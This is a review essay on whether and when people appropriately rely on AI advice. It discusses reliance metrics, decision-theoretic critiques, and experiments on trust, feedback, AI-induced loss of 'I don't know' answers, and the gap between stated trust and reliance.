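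A rational agent would now follow the tool on the ordinary images and reject it on the unusual ones, and would be right about 50 + 27 + 7 = 84 patients. This agent follows the tool 30 times, as often as the doctor does, so the doctor's 6-point loss comes entirely from following the tool in the wrong cases. A hospital should encourage the doctor to follow the tool more in the first version and teach the doctor to recognise unusual images in this one, but RAIR and RSR can't be used to distinguish the two situations.

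Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The rational agent meets this standard in the second version, with 84 against the tool's 80. In the first version it only equals the tool, so its reliance would not be appropriate, even though nobody could have done better. Schemmer and colleagues would probably not apply their definition to that version, because they limit their analysis to tasks where many errors follow a pattern. They agree that if an AI's errors are undetectable, people should follow whichever is more accurate, themselves or the AI.

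Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the rational agent's gain over the better of the person and the AI. That gain is 84 − 80 = 4 in the second version but zero in the first, so it is safer to give the losses there in points.

### Estimating the benchmark from real data

Real X-rays all differ from one another rather than falling into two kinds, so researchers have to decide which differences count as information. If they treat every image as its own kind, the agent in effect knows the right answer to each one and scores 90. It would follow the tool in exactly the 30 disagreements where the tool is right. The doctor also followed the tool 30 times, so all 12 points of the doctor's shortfall would count as poor discrimination. The first version led to the opposite conclusion from the same 100 answers.

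Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check that the agent's score holds up on cases they set aside. The quality of the split therefore depends on the grouping. Groups that are too fine make people appear to have missed signs that were never there, and groups that are too coarse hide real signs that people missed.

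In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than a rational agent would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main analysis used the upper bound, which tends to exaggerate discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report that grouping the questions led to the same conclusion.

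Their method, like RAIR and RSR, also requires knowing what people would have answered without the AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice. But answering first may change how people use the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another 2021 experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction relied on it at a rate closer to the best rate than those who saw it immediately. If the same is true of doctors, a hospital that displays the AI's answer alongside the X-ray can't assume its doctors will rely on the AI at the rates measured in experiments where doctors answered first.

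### When systems outperform people

If a doctor and an AI tool were equally accurate, the doctor would have as many chances to wrongly accept the tool's advice as to wrongly reject it when they disagreed. As AI systems become more accurate than the people they advise, they are right in a growing share of disagreements, so habitually rejecting their advice does more harm than habitually accepting it.

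Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October 2026. An AI system and human physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before diagnosing. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

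Suppose one of these physicians received the AI's diagnosis as advice on 100 of the hard cases. If their errors were independent, only the AI would be right in about 53 cases and only the physician in about 6. A physician who rejected the AI's correct diagnosis in one in nine of the 53 cases would make as many avoidable errors as one who accepted its wrong diagnosis in all 6. Errors are probably not independent, since a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. That would lower both counts by the same number, keeping the gap at 47, so the ratio between them would be even larger.

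The comparison has limits. As Revell (2026) makes clear in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, the physicians were generalists, and specialists might have come closer to the AI. The physicians also didn't see the AI's diagnoses, so the study measured what could be lost by rejecting them, not how often physicians would do so. Accepting every AI diagnosis could still be the worse policy if one of the 6 errors would kill a patient while most of the 53 missed diagnoses would only delay treatment.

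Berger and colleagues reach the same general conclusion from their model. Leaning towards accepting an AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm them when the person is more accurate. Yet Raees and Papangelis find that experiments focus on over-reliance and somewhat neglect under-reliance. That emphasis made more sense when people were usually more accurate than the AI.

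### Problems without a settled answer

Every measure of appropriate reliance so far requires someone to know the right answer, a limitation that Benk and Sokol illustrate with their hiker in the storm. They argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrating trust or reliance far beyond the problems it suits, because it also rests on two other assumptions:

- The standard for judging the AI stays the same, although advice can change what people want.
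- The problem is fixed, so that everyone already knows the goals, the options and the possible outcomes.

These assumptions hold in what decision theorists call a small world, such as the one a doctor faces when looking for a collapsed lung. A frail patient deciding about surgery may be in a large world. The patient may not know how much a longer life is worth compared with a more comfortable one, and may change their mind while discussing it. If the patient follows an AI's recommendation to have surgery, we can't use a table of right and wrong answers to tell whether they relied on it too much.

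Benk and Sokol also think that trust is too narrow a focus in such cases. People facing uncertainty can delegate a choice to an adviser, but they can also follow a rule, take a small reversible step or wait. When an experiment offers only "accept" and "reject", its designers have already made the difficult decisions about which goals and options to consider. Benk and Sokol accept that Guo and colleagues have made the study of reliance more rigorous, but say that the method works only because it starts from a problem that someone has already defined.

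Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, have almost the opposite complaint, that most experiments don't define the decision problem fully enough. They argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave the person enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible answers, how each will be scored, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth. Researchers should then compare each decision with the best choice given that information, regardless of the outcome, so taking an umbrella because rain is forecast isn't a mistake even if it stays dry.

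By this standard, the doctor's 2-point loss is a mistake only if the doctor could have learned that the tool is usually right even about unusual images and that the researchers count a missed collapse and a false alarm as equally bad. A doctor who considers wrongly trusting the tool twice as bad as wrongly overriding it would be right to reject its advice on every unusual image. The researchers would then be scoring the doctor on a different problem from the one the doctor was solving.

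Few experiments pass the test. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions with AI advice from 2018 to 2021 and found that their standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in even one version of the experiment. Only 7 clearly used the same rule to score participants in the analysis and to determine their pay.

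Schemmer's experiment shows how RAIR can mislead. His team asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who received AI advice without explanations had a RAIR of only 0.30, which the researchers regarded as severe under-reliance. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on half of them, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. In the group without explanations, 55.5 percent of first answers were right. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were therefore right more often than it was, so someone with no other clue would have done best to reject all its advice.

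Hullman and colleagues anticipate the objection that many real decisions don't have a settled goal. They reply that researchers can still study these decisions, but should describe what people do and not claim that people decided badly. A study without a defined problem can even show that advice changed people's answers. Benk and Sokol object that this reply ties the field to one conception of decision making and excludes the settings that interest people most.

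The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hullman and colleagues make a claim about what evidence can support, while Benk and Sokol make one about what is worth studying. The first claim holds in a large world too. If nobody can say what the frail patient should have chosen, nobody can say that the patient relied too much. Benk and Sokol are also right that a precise over-reliance rate is of little use if the researchers invented the goal to obtain it. Some problems can be moved out of the large-world category. If the patient decides, before seeing any advice, how to weigh longer life against comfort, researchers can ask whether following the AI served those priorities, although the patient may later revise them.

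For problems that stay unsettled, Benk and Sokol suggest judging the process by whether the decision was set up to reflect the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice successful, however sound the reasoning, and they don't yet offer a way to score a process. Hullman and colleagues would accept a different standard if it were justified as rigorously as their own. Without such a standard, a study of surgical advice can report how often patients followed the AI and how they reached their decisions, but not a rate of over-reliance.

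## When trust does not follow the system's reliability

People could correct their trust in a system through experience. They receive advice, find out whether it was right, and update their opinion. A simple model of this treats a doctor's first impression of the X-ray tool as if it came from a number of earlier cases:

expected accuracy = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) / (imagined cases + observed cases)

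Suppose the doctor's first impression carries as much weight as seeing the system get 8 of 10 cases right. If the next four answers are wrong, the doctor's estimate of its accuracy falls from 80 percent to 8/14, or 57 percent. If all four are right, the estimate rises only to 12/14, or 86 percent. People who start with high trust therefore have more to lose than to gain, even if they aren't especially sensitive to errors. A first impression can also be so firm that a few errors hardly matter. If it carried the weight of 100 cases, again with 80 percent right, the doctor would still expect 77 percent accuracy after four errors.

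This only works if the doctor sees the errors, sees them soon enough to connect them with the advice, and can tell that the tool caused them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, explain why these conditions often don't hold in everyday use of AI. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so mistakes are hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may come much later. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the AI's advice, and some historical and political questions are never settled.

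Feedback can also be one-sided. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and the tool flags 80 of those 100, along with 20 patients without one. If the hospital orders a second scan only for flagged patients, the doctor learns about the 20 false alarms but may never hear about the 20 missed cases.

### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

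In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, even a false one. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the main outcome measured was how many participants switched to its answer.

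The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Both experiments ended with a question the student had felt very unsure about, and the AI argued for the right answer about half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with a question the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95 percent on average), so switching answers was always a mistake. The table gives the percentage of students who switched after a conversation.

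| Adviser's record | Exp. 1, feedback | Exp. 2, no feedback | Exp. 3, feedback | Exp. 3, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95 | 90 | 67 | 38 |
| Right half the time | 80 | 88 | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61 | 89 | 21 | 48 |

With feedback, students relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. In Experiment 1, they still relied too much on the adviser that had always been wrong. 61 percent switched to its answer, compared with the roughly 40 percent the researchers would have expected by chance. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the other answer must be correct. A student who had learned from the first four conversations that the adviser was always wrong would never have switched.

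Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in Experiment 3 could be due to chance. In Experiment 2, which resembles Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust, the researchers changed the adviser's accuracy from 100 percent to zero, and students' reliance stayed the same.

The comparison in Experiment 3 is the most convincing because students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. It also shows that feedback can increase reliance as well as reduce it. Students who knew that the adviser had been right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice more often than those who had the same adviser but no feedback (67 versus 38 percent). Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record could still be sensible, since 45 percent of the answers that participants across the experiments gave with at least 90 percent confidence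 were wrong.

Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint that stated the AI's answer. With feedback, 25 percent switched if earlier hints had been right and 6 percent if earlier hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Conversation made the AI more persuasive, but students did not need conversation to learn whether the AI was reliable.

### Errors that people partly noticed

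The students in Experiment 2 had some idea that the worse advisers made mistakes. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0. They also rated the always-right adviser slightly more reliable (4.5 against 3.9), though the difference could be due to chance. Yet they followed all three advisers about equally often on the last question.

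Students gave these ratings after the last decision, so those who had resisted the adviser several times might have inferred from their own resistance that the adviser was often wrong.

Students did resist wrong answers in the earlier conversations, about questions they felt sure of. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, when the adviser had no track record, it persuaded 88 percent of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54 percent when it argued for a wrong answer. But resisting one false claim did not make students more sceptical of the next. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

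Even with feedback, students could not tell why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, those with the always-wrong adviser considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). The reason for the errors matters because a user can still ask an adviser that is weak at probability about other subjects, but one that intends to mislead may do so on any subject.

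### AI advisers compared with human ones

In Experiment 4, researchers recruited 386 adults online and gave each decision-maker either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, without saying which. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, decision-makers ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time.

Participants followed the AI more when it had a good record, but there was no clear effect for human advisers. On the last question, 90 percent of them switched to the AI's answer if the AI had always been right, compared with 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

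One possible reason is that the human advisers had to defend answers they did not understand. Even when the researchers assigned them the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One claimed that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. Feedback may have confirmed that the adviser's answer was right while the explanation made the adviser look ignorant. Because the experiment compared an AI that argued fluently about physics with members of the public who mostly could not, it does not show that people generally trust an AI more than a human expert.

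Participants also relied heavily on the AI from the start. In the first conversation, 83 percent of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. This is broadly right, but a rate that starts at 83 percent has little room to rise, and their data contain some gains. The first conversations included more true claims than the last. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74 to 90 percent.

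All four experiments have limits. The first three used students at one American university, and the questions were so hard that participants got only about half of them right at first. Nobody was paid for correct answers. GPT-4.5 has since been withdrawn, and both models are older than the ones people use now. The researchers instructed the models to persuade. Ordinary AI errors are unintended and might be easier or harder to spot. Few real systems are wrong four times in a row. Users of a good system would see errors much less often, so they would need far more cases to learn where it fails.

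### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People can also decline to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question unanswered, and some could also consult an AI.

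Following a reliable AI is usually sensible, so the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, where following it would do harm. The questions were about details too minor for people to have written much about online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The drop was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

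With no money at stake, participants answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for declining. These incentives made them consult the AI somewhat less and answer more accurately, but they still rarely declined. In the paper's Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake got 17 percent of questions right, declined 2 percent and got about 81 percent wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, though either group could have avoided any loss by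 declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that these results cannot reflect sensible delegation, since the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions because the AI got them wrong. Someone who has often received correct facts from AI systems could reasonably expect another, and several stronger models the researchers tried were frequently right on all but the hardest question. The experiments show that people did not detect a particular area where the AI was unreliable, and that its answers made them feel much surer than they should have. The researchers did not measure trust, but they list it as one possible cause, along with the lower effort of giving an answer already on the screen.

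### Errors that people can check for themselves

Even without feedback, people respond to the accuracy of advice when they have something to compare it with. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI. Three scores were close to a standard the researchers had set with help from graduate students in the field, and three were 40 percent too low.

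Participants trusted the AI less after the inaccurate scores (2.5 out of 5) than after the accurate ones (3.0). Their own ratings also differed more from the inaccurate scores (by 27 points on average) than from the accurate ones (15 points).

Hunsicker and colleagues propose that inaccurate scores reduce trust by violating expectations. After each applicant, participants rated how closely the AI's score matched what they had expected. In the statistical model, accuracy had a total effect of 0.44 points on trust, all of it through expectations. Participants also moved 12.3 points closer to accurate scores than to inaccurate ones, and expectations accounted for 5.3 of those points. The rest may have been due to anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen.

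The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that accuracy mattered. Participants rated their trust and expectations together, and a person who dislikes a score may call it both unexpected and untrustworthy. The researchers also gave expectations their central role only after registering a different model.

The errors were large, but participants noticed them less than one might expect. After each set of three applicants, they rated the accuracy of the AI's outputs, giving an average of 2.7 out of 5 for the accurate set and 2.5 for the inaccurate one. Smaller errors, or errors in both directions, would presumably be harder to notice.

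Clinicians can also judge some advice before they learn the outcome. In Choudhury's study, they rated incorrect recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones before receiving feedback on the case. Trust fell over time among clinicians who saw one series of cases and stayed fairly stable among those who saw another, so errors do not reduce trust at a fixed rate.

### When an AI gets worse and then recovers

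In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked 131 people to sort geometric shapes into two types or to tell real images from AI-generated ones, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent before returning to 90 percent. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the task.

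The paper is inconsistent about what happened to trust. According to its discussion and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose after the advice got worse, and neither recovered when the advice improved. Paderborn University's press release, *AI study shows*, gives the same account. But according to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell. The coefficients in the regression tables also indicate that trust rose, if one applies the weights printed with them. The data are public, so a reanalysis could settle which account is correct. Until then, the study is poor evidence that trust either rose or fell.

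Its results on behaviour are clearer. Participants' final answers matched the AI's in 86 percent of cases where the AI was right and 45 percent where it was wrong. Their ability to tell the categories apart, measured with signal detection theory, fell from 2.0 to about 1.35 while the advice was bad and returned to 2.0 when it improved. The bad advice seems to have had no lasting effect on how well participants used later advice.

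Peters and Scharlau also told some participants to stay cautious, because the AI could make errors and human intuition was useful for spotting them. The warning did not help and may have done slight harm. The cautious group benefited less from correct advice, and its small advantage on wrong advice could have been due to chance. Only one of the study's four experiments showed the expected benefit.

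Other warnings have worked better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from an AI. In one of its experiments, 93 percent of participants told about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82 percent of the others. Since most people noticed errors even without a warning, failing to notice them cannot be the only reason people follow bad advice.

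### When agreement can replace feedback

Two older studies of human advisers, which Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people can learn how good an adviser is without being told the right answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people when historical events had happened and gave them an adviser's estimates. Someone who doesn't know exactly when the American constitution was signed can still tell that an estimate of 1450 is absurd. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful sign of a good adviser if people are usually right when they and the adviser agree.

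A doctor could judge the X-ray tool in the same way, by how often it agrees with the doctor's own diagnosis. If the doctor is right with probability p, the tool is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then on yes-or-no questions

chance of agreement = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a).

The first part covers cases where the doctor and the tool are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. The table shows how often doctors of different ability would agree with a good tool and a poor one. The last column shows roughly how many cases a doctor would need to see for an 80 percent chance of telling that the tool was the good one, by the usual statistical standard.

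| Doctor's own accuracy | Agreement with a tool that is 95% accurate | Agreement with a tool that is 60% accurate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 58% | 20 |
| 60% | 59% | 52% | 400 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

With feedback after every case, any of these doctors would need only about 11 cases. Feedback therefore adds little for a doctor who knows the subject well but is essential for one who is guessing.

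This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Hunsicker's participants could judge the advice against the CVs, and Choudhury's clinicians could judge it against their medical knowledge. Jones and colleagues made such comparisons uninformative by choosing the first four questions so that each student had been right on two and wrong on two, with high confidence in all four. An adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with the student twice, so students could not tell them apart by counting agreements.

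They could still judge the quality of the adviser's arguments, and sometimes they did. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, students who disagreed with the adviser adopted its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. With one-line hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent, so the adviser was more persuasive when it was right only if students could discuss the question. This advantage was also larger among people who were more confident in their own answers. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90 percent confident, and about 1 point with people who were 50 percent confident.

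The studies also measured different things. Most of the evidence that people can manage without feedback concerns the advice in front of them, while Jones and colleagues tested whether earlier errors affected reliance on a new question. To reject a wrong answer about a familiar subject, people only have to recognize that it is wrong, but to trust the same system less on the next, unfamiliar question, they have to draw a conclusion about the system as a whole. Hunsicker's data fit this distinction. The inaccurate scores reduced trust ratings given after individual applicants by 0.44 points, but ratings of the system's overall competence by only 0.18.

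Judging a system by agreement is also misleading when the system is better than the user. A doctor who is right 60 percent of the time will disagree with a perfect tool on 40 percent of patients. If the doctor treats every disagreement as the tool's error, the tool will seem only 60 percent accurate. Without feedback, people can therefore trust a bad system too much and an excellent one too little.

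### Following a robot that has just failed

People sometimes keep relying on a system after seeing it make errors. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes a 2016 experiment in which people in a mock building fire followed a guide robot that had already proved unreliable, some of them after hearing that it had broken down. R&D World reported that 37 of 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it, and three left through the marked emergency exit.

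Real evacuations are difficult and costly to stage, so *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to simulate them. A later virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced produced a similar result. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into simulated danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

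In these experiments, the errors were visible, recent and clearly the robot's own. The simple learning model would explain the result if people arrived with such a strong belief that an emergency robot must know the building that one or two failures hardly changed it. They may also have thought that the robot's getting lost earlier was little guide to whether it could find an exit during a fire. Or they may have stopped trusting the robot but followed it anyway because they were under pressure and had no better plan. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by observing behaviour alone. They would have to ask participants, before the fire starts, how likely they think the robot is to lead them out.

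## When people rely on systems they say they distrust, and the reverse

Someone who follows a robot they have just seen fail may be relying on it without trusting it. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to measure stated trust and reliance in the same people.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, participants saw grades, background data and an AI's prediction of whether the student would graduate or drop out, and then made the final decision. The researchers simulated the AI's predictions and made 11 of the 15 correct. Participants rated their trust in the AI after the last case, before learning how many of their own decisions had been correct.

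The correlation between stated trust and the agreement rate was 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.35. About half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could also calculate a switch rate for them. The switch rate's correlation with stated trust was also 0.25 (0.09 to 0.39). A correlation of 0.25 means that stated trust accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in reliance.

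Spillner and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to answer first, hoping this would make them rely less on wrong advice, but over-reliance increased (β = 0.46, p = 0.001). In their model, that coefficient multiplies the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6, which would raise a 45 percent chance to 56 percent. Answering first had no overall effect on stated trust, so a company that tracked only trust ratings would have missed the increase in over-reliance.

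In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who felt they knew enough about the subject trusted the AI more (β = 0.24) but did not detectably rely on it more. The researchers suggest that the AI may have seemed trustworthy to these participants because its predictions confirmed their own reasoning. Someone whose first answers usually match the AI's can trust it highly but rarely have a reason to change their answer.

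### Preferring human advisers but using AI advice

People can also prefer one adviser but follow another's advice just as much. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they would rather have a human or an AI adviser. Participants then played an investment game with real incentives. In each of 26 or 32 rounds, they chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again.

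In the first experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.43, so participants moved a little less than halfway towards the advice. They slightly preferred human advisers but gave AI advice about as much weight as human advice. The second experiment replicated both results.

A later paper, also called *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, found that participants who strongly preferred a human or an AI adviser gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, so its abstract goes too far in concluding that preference and the use of advice are independent. The average preference was only 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 means indifference. If the strongest preference for humans made a person give human advice 0.2 more weight than AI advice, and the effect were proportional, an average preference of 57 would produce a difference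 of less than 0.03, which would be hard to detect.

Other researchers have found that people do resist AI advice. In a study described in Quartz's *When it comes to investing and planning your financial future*, 3,600 people in the United States imagined receiving advice about the stock market, and they were generally less likely to follow it if they knew that AI was involved. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". One possible reason for the conflict with Musso and Kappes's results is that their participants had money at stake and saw dozens of pieces of advice, while people imagining a single piece of advice can judge it by little except its source.

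### Pooled estimates

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance as behaviour. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low". An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, covers 14 articles and gives a weighted average correlation of 0.15, which means trust accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in dependence. That average may be slightly too high, because one article reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a nonsignificant one.

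The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Chance accounts for some of this spread. If every study had 30 participants and the true correlation were always 0.15, the results would still have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The rest probably reflects real differences between settings. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also concludes that trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but the strength of the relationship varies widely.

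Some of the classic evidence that trust and use are closely linked comes from a 1996 paper by Muir and Moray, in which operators could run a process by hand or leave it to automation. The operators' use of the automation correlated highly with their trust in it, and they rejected automation they distrusted. They also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

The correlation between trust and reliance depends partly on how much the systems in a study differ. All of Spillner's participants used the same AI, so only differences between people could produce a correlation. When a study includes good and bad systems, people tend to trust and rely on the good ones more. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 among the users of each of two tools. If users of the better tool average two standard deviations higher on trust and one standard deviation higher on reliance, the correlation across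 all users will be about 0.47. A high correlation can therefore arise because people trust and use better systems more, even if trust poorly predicts which users of a single system will rely on it most.

### How much of the gap comes from measurement

A low correlation could also mean that researchers measured trust or reliance badly. Random errors in two measures add to the spread of each but not to what they share, so they shrink the correlation:

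observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of reliance measure)

Reliability here means how consistent a measurement is. If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, researchers using a trust scale with a reliability of 0.8 and a reliance measure with a reliability of 0.5 will observe a correlation of about 0.32.

Measures of reliance can be very noisy, because many experiments record only a dozen or so decisions per person. Spillner's figures allow a rough estimate. Participants agreed with the AI 73.3 percent of the time on average, and their individual rates had a standard deviation of 0.125. If every participant had had the same 73.3 percent chance of agreeing on every case, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of

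√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15) = 0.114.

Most of the apparent differences between participants could therefore be luck. This calculation slightly overestimates the role of luck, because people agreed with right advice more often than with wrong advice. After correcting for this, about a quarter of the variance seems to reflect real differences in reliance (a reliability of 0.25).

If the trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.53. A similar calculation for the switch rate gives about 0.4. These estimates are uncertain, since the confidence interval for the agreement rate alone would run from about 0.3 to 0.74. The agreement rate and the switch rate correlated at 0.70, but this doesn't show that either is precise, because both count the same switches.

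Measurement error therefore explains much of the gap in Spillner's study, though probably not all of it. A true correlation of 0.53 would still leave more than 70 percent of the variation in reliance unexplained. Measurement error accounts for less of the gap in Patton, where the average correlation was 0.15. The true correlation would be only 0.24 if the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5, and only about 0.32 even if the measure were as noisy as the one in Spillner's study.

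Researchers can also create a gap between stated trust and use by comparing a general attitude with a specific act. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that concern about AI is high in the United States, but many people say they use it regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern across countries in a Gallup study. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

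Neither result shows that people rely on advice they distrust. A person can fear what AI will do to jobs and still reasonably expect it to add up a household budget correctly. In the comparison between countries, the people who worry and the people who use AI every day may also be different people.

"Using AI" can mean very different things. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors, in which 54 percent had used AI to get information about investments and 43 percent said they would use it when deciding where to invest. An investor can ask a chatbot what a bond fund is without letting it choose one.

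In Musso and Kappes's results, participants' intentions to take the advice predicted what they did better than their preference between advisers, which suggests how much the choice of question matters. A preference is a comparison, and someone who rates humans at 8 out of 10 and AI at 7 prefers humans but has good reason to listen to either. Asking people what they intend to do avoids this mismatch, but it measures trust less directly, since people can intend to follow advice for many other reasons.

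In Spillner's experiment, answering first increased over-reliance with no sign of a matching rise in trust. Measurement problems can't easily explain the increase, because random errors make a comparison between randomly assigned groups less precise but don't create a difference on average. The experiment could have missed a small change in trust, but it is still better evidence than the weak correlation that reliance can change without a matching change in trust.

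### Why people rely on systems they distrust

The interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* give the most direct account of reliance without trust, but they covered only eight graduate students in computer science. Each student spent 60 to 75 minutes comparing explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, and talked about how they get help with their studies. The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible than AI but went to them less often, because they feared embarrassment or judgement. One student called AI terrible at maths but had no other source of help at two in the morning. Another, who knew that AI makes mistakes, said "I use it way more than I probably should."

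The researchers conclude that trust depends on judgements about competence, while reliance depends on access, anonymity and social cost. Eight interviews can show that such motives exist, but not how common or strong they are. The students also reported their own reliance, which nobody observed, and they mostly described which sources they consult, not which answers they accept. The student who admitted to using AI too much also said that it was possible to check its answers in private, and someone who often consults a doubtful source but checks its answers is not over-relying on it.

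Fear of being judged may also affect what people mean by trust. MIT IDE's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes people who are more willing to discuss an embarrassing financial situation with AI because it won't judge them. The article calls this trust, although it has little to do with whether the advice is right. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, these people trust the AI to keep a different contract. A student who rates AI low for accuracy may still trust it not to judge them for asking.

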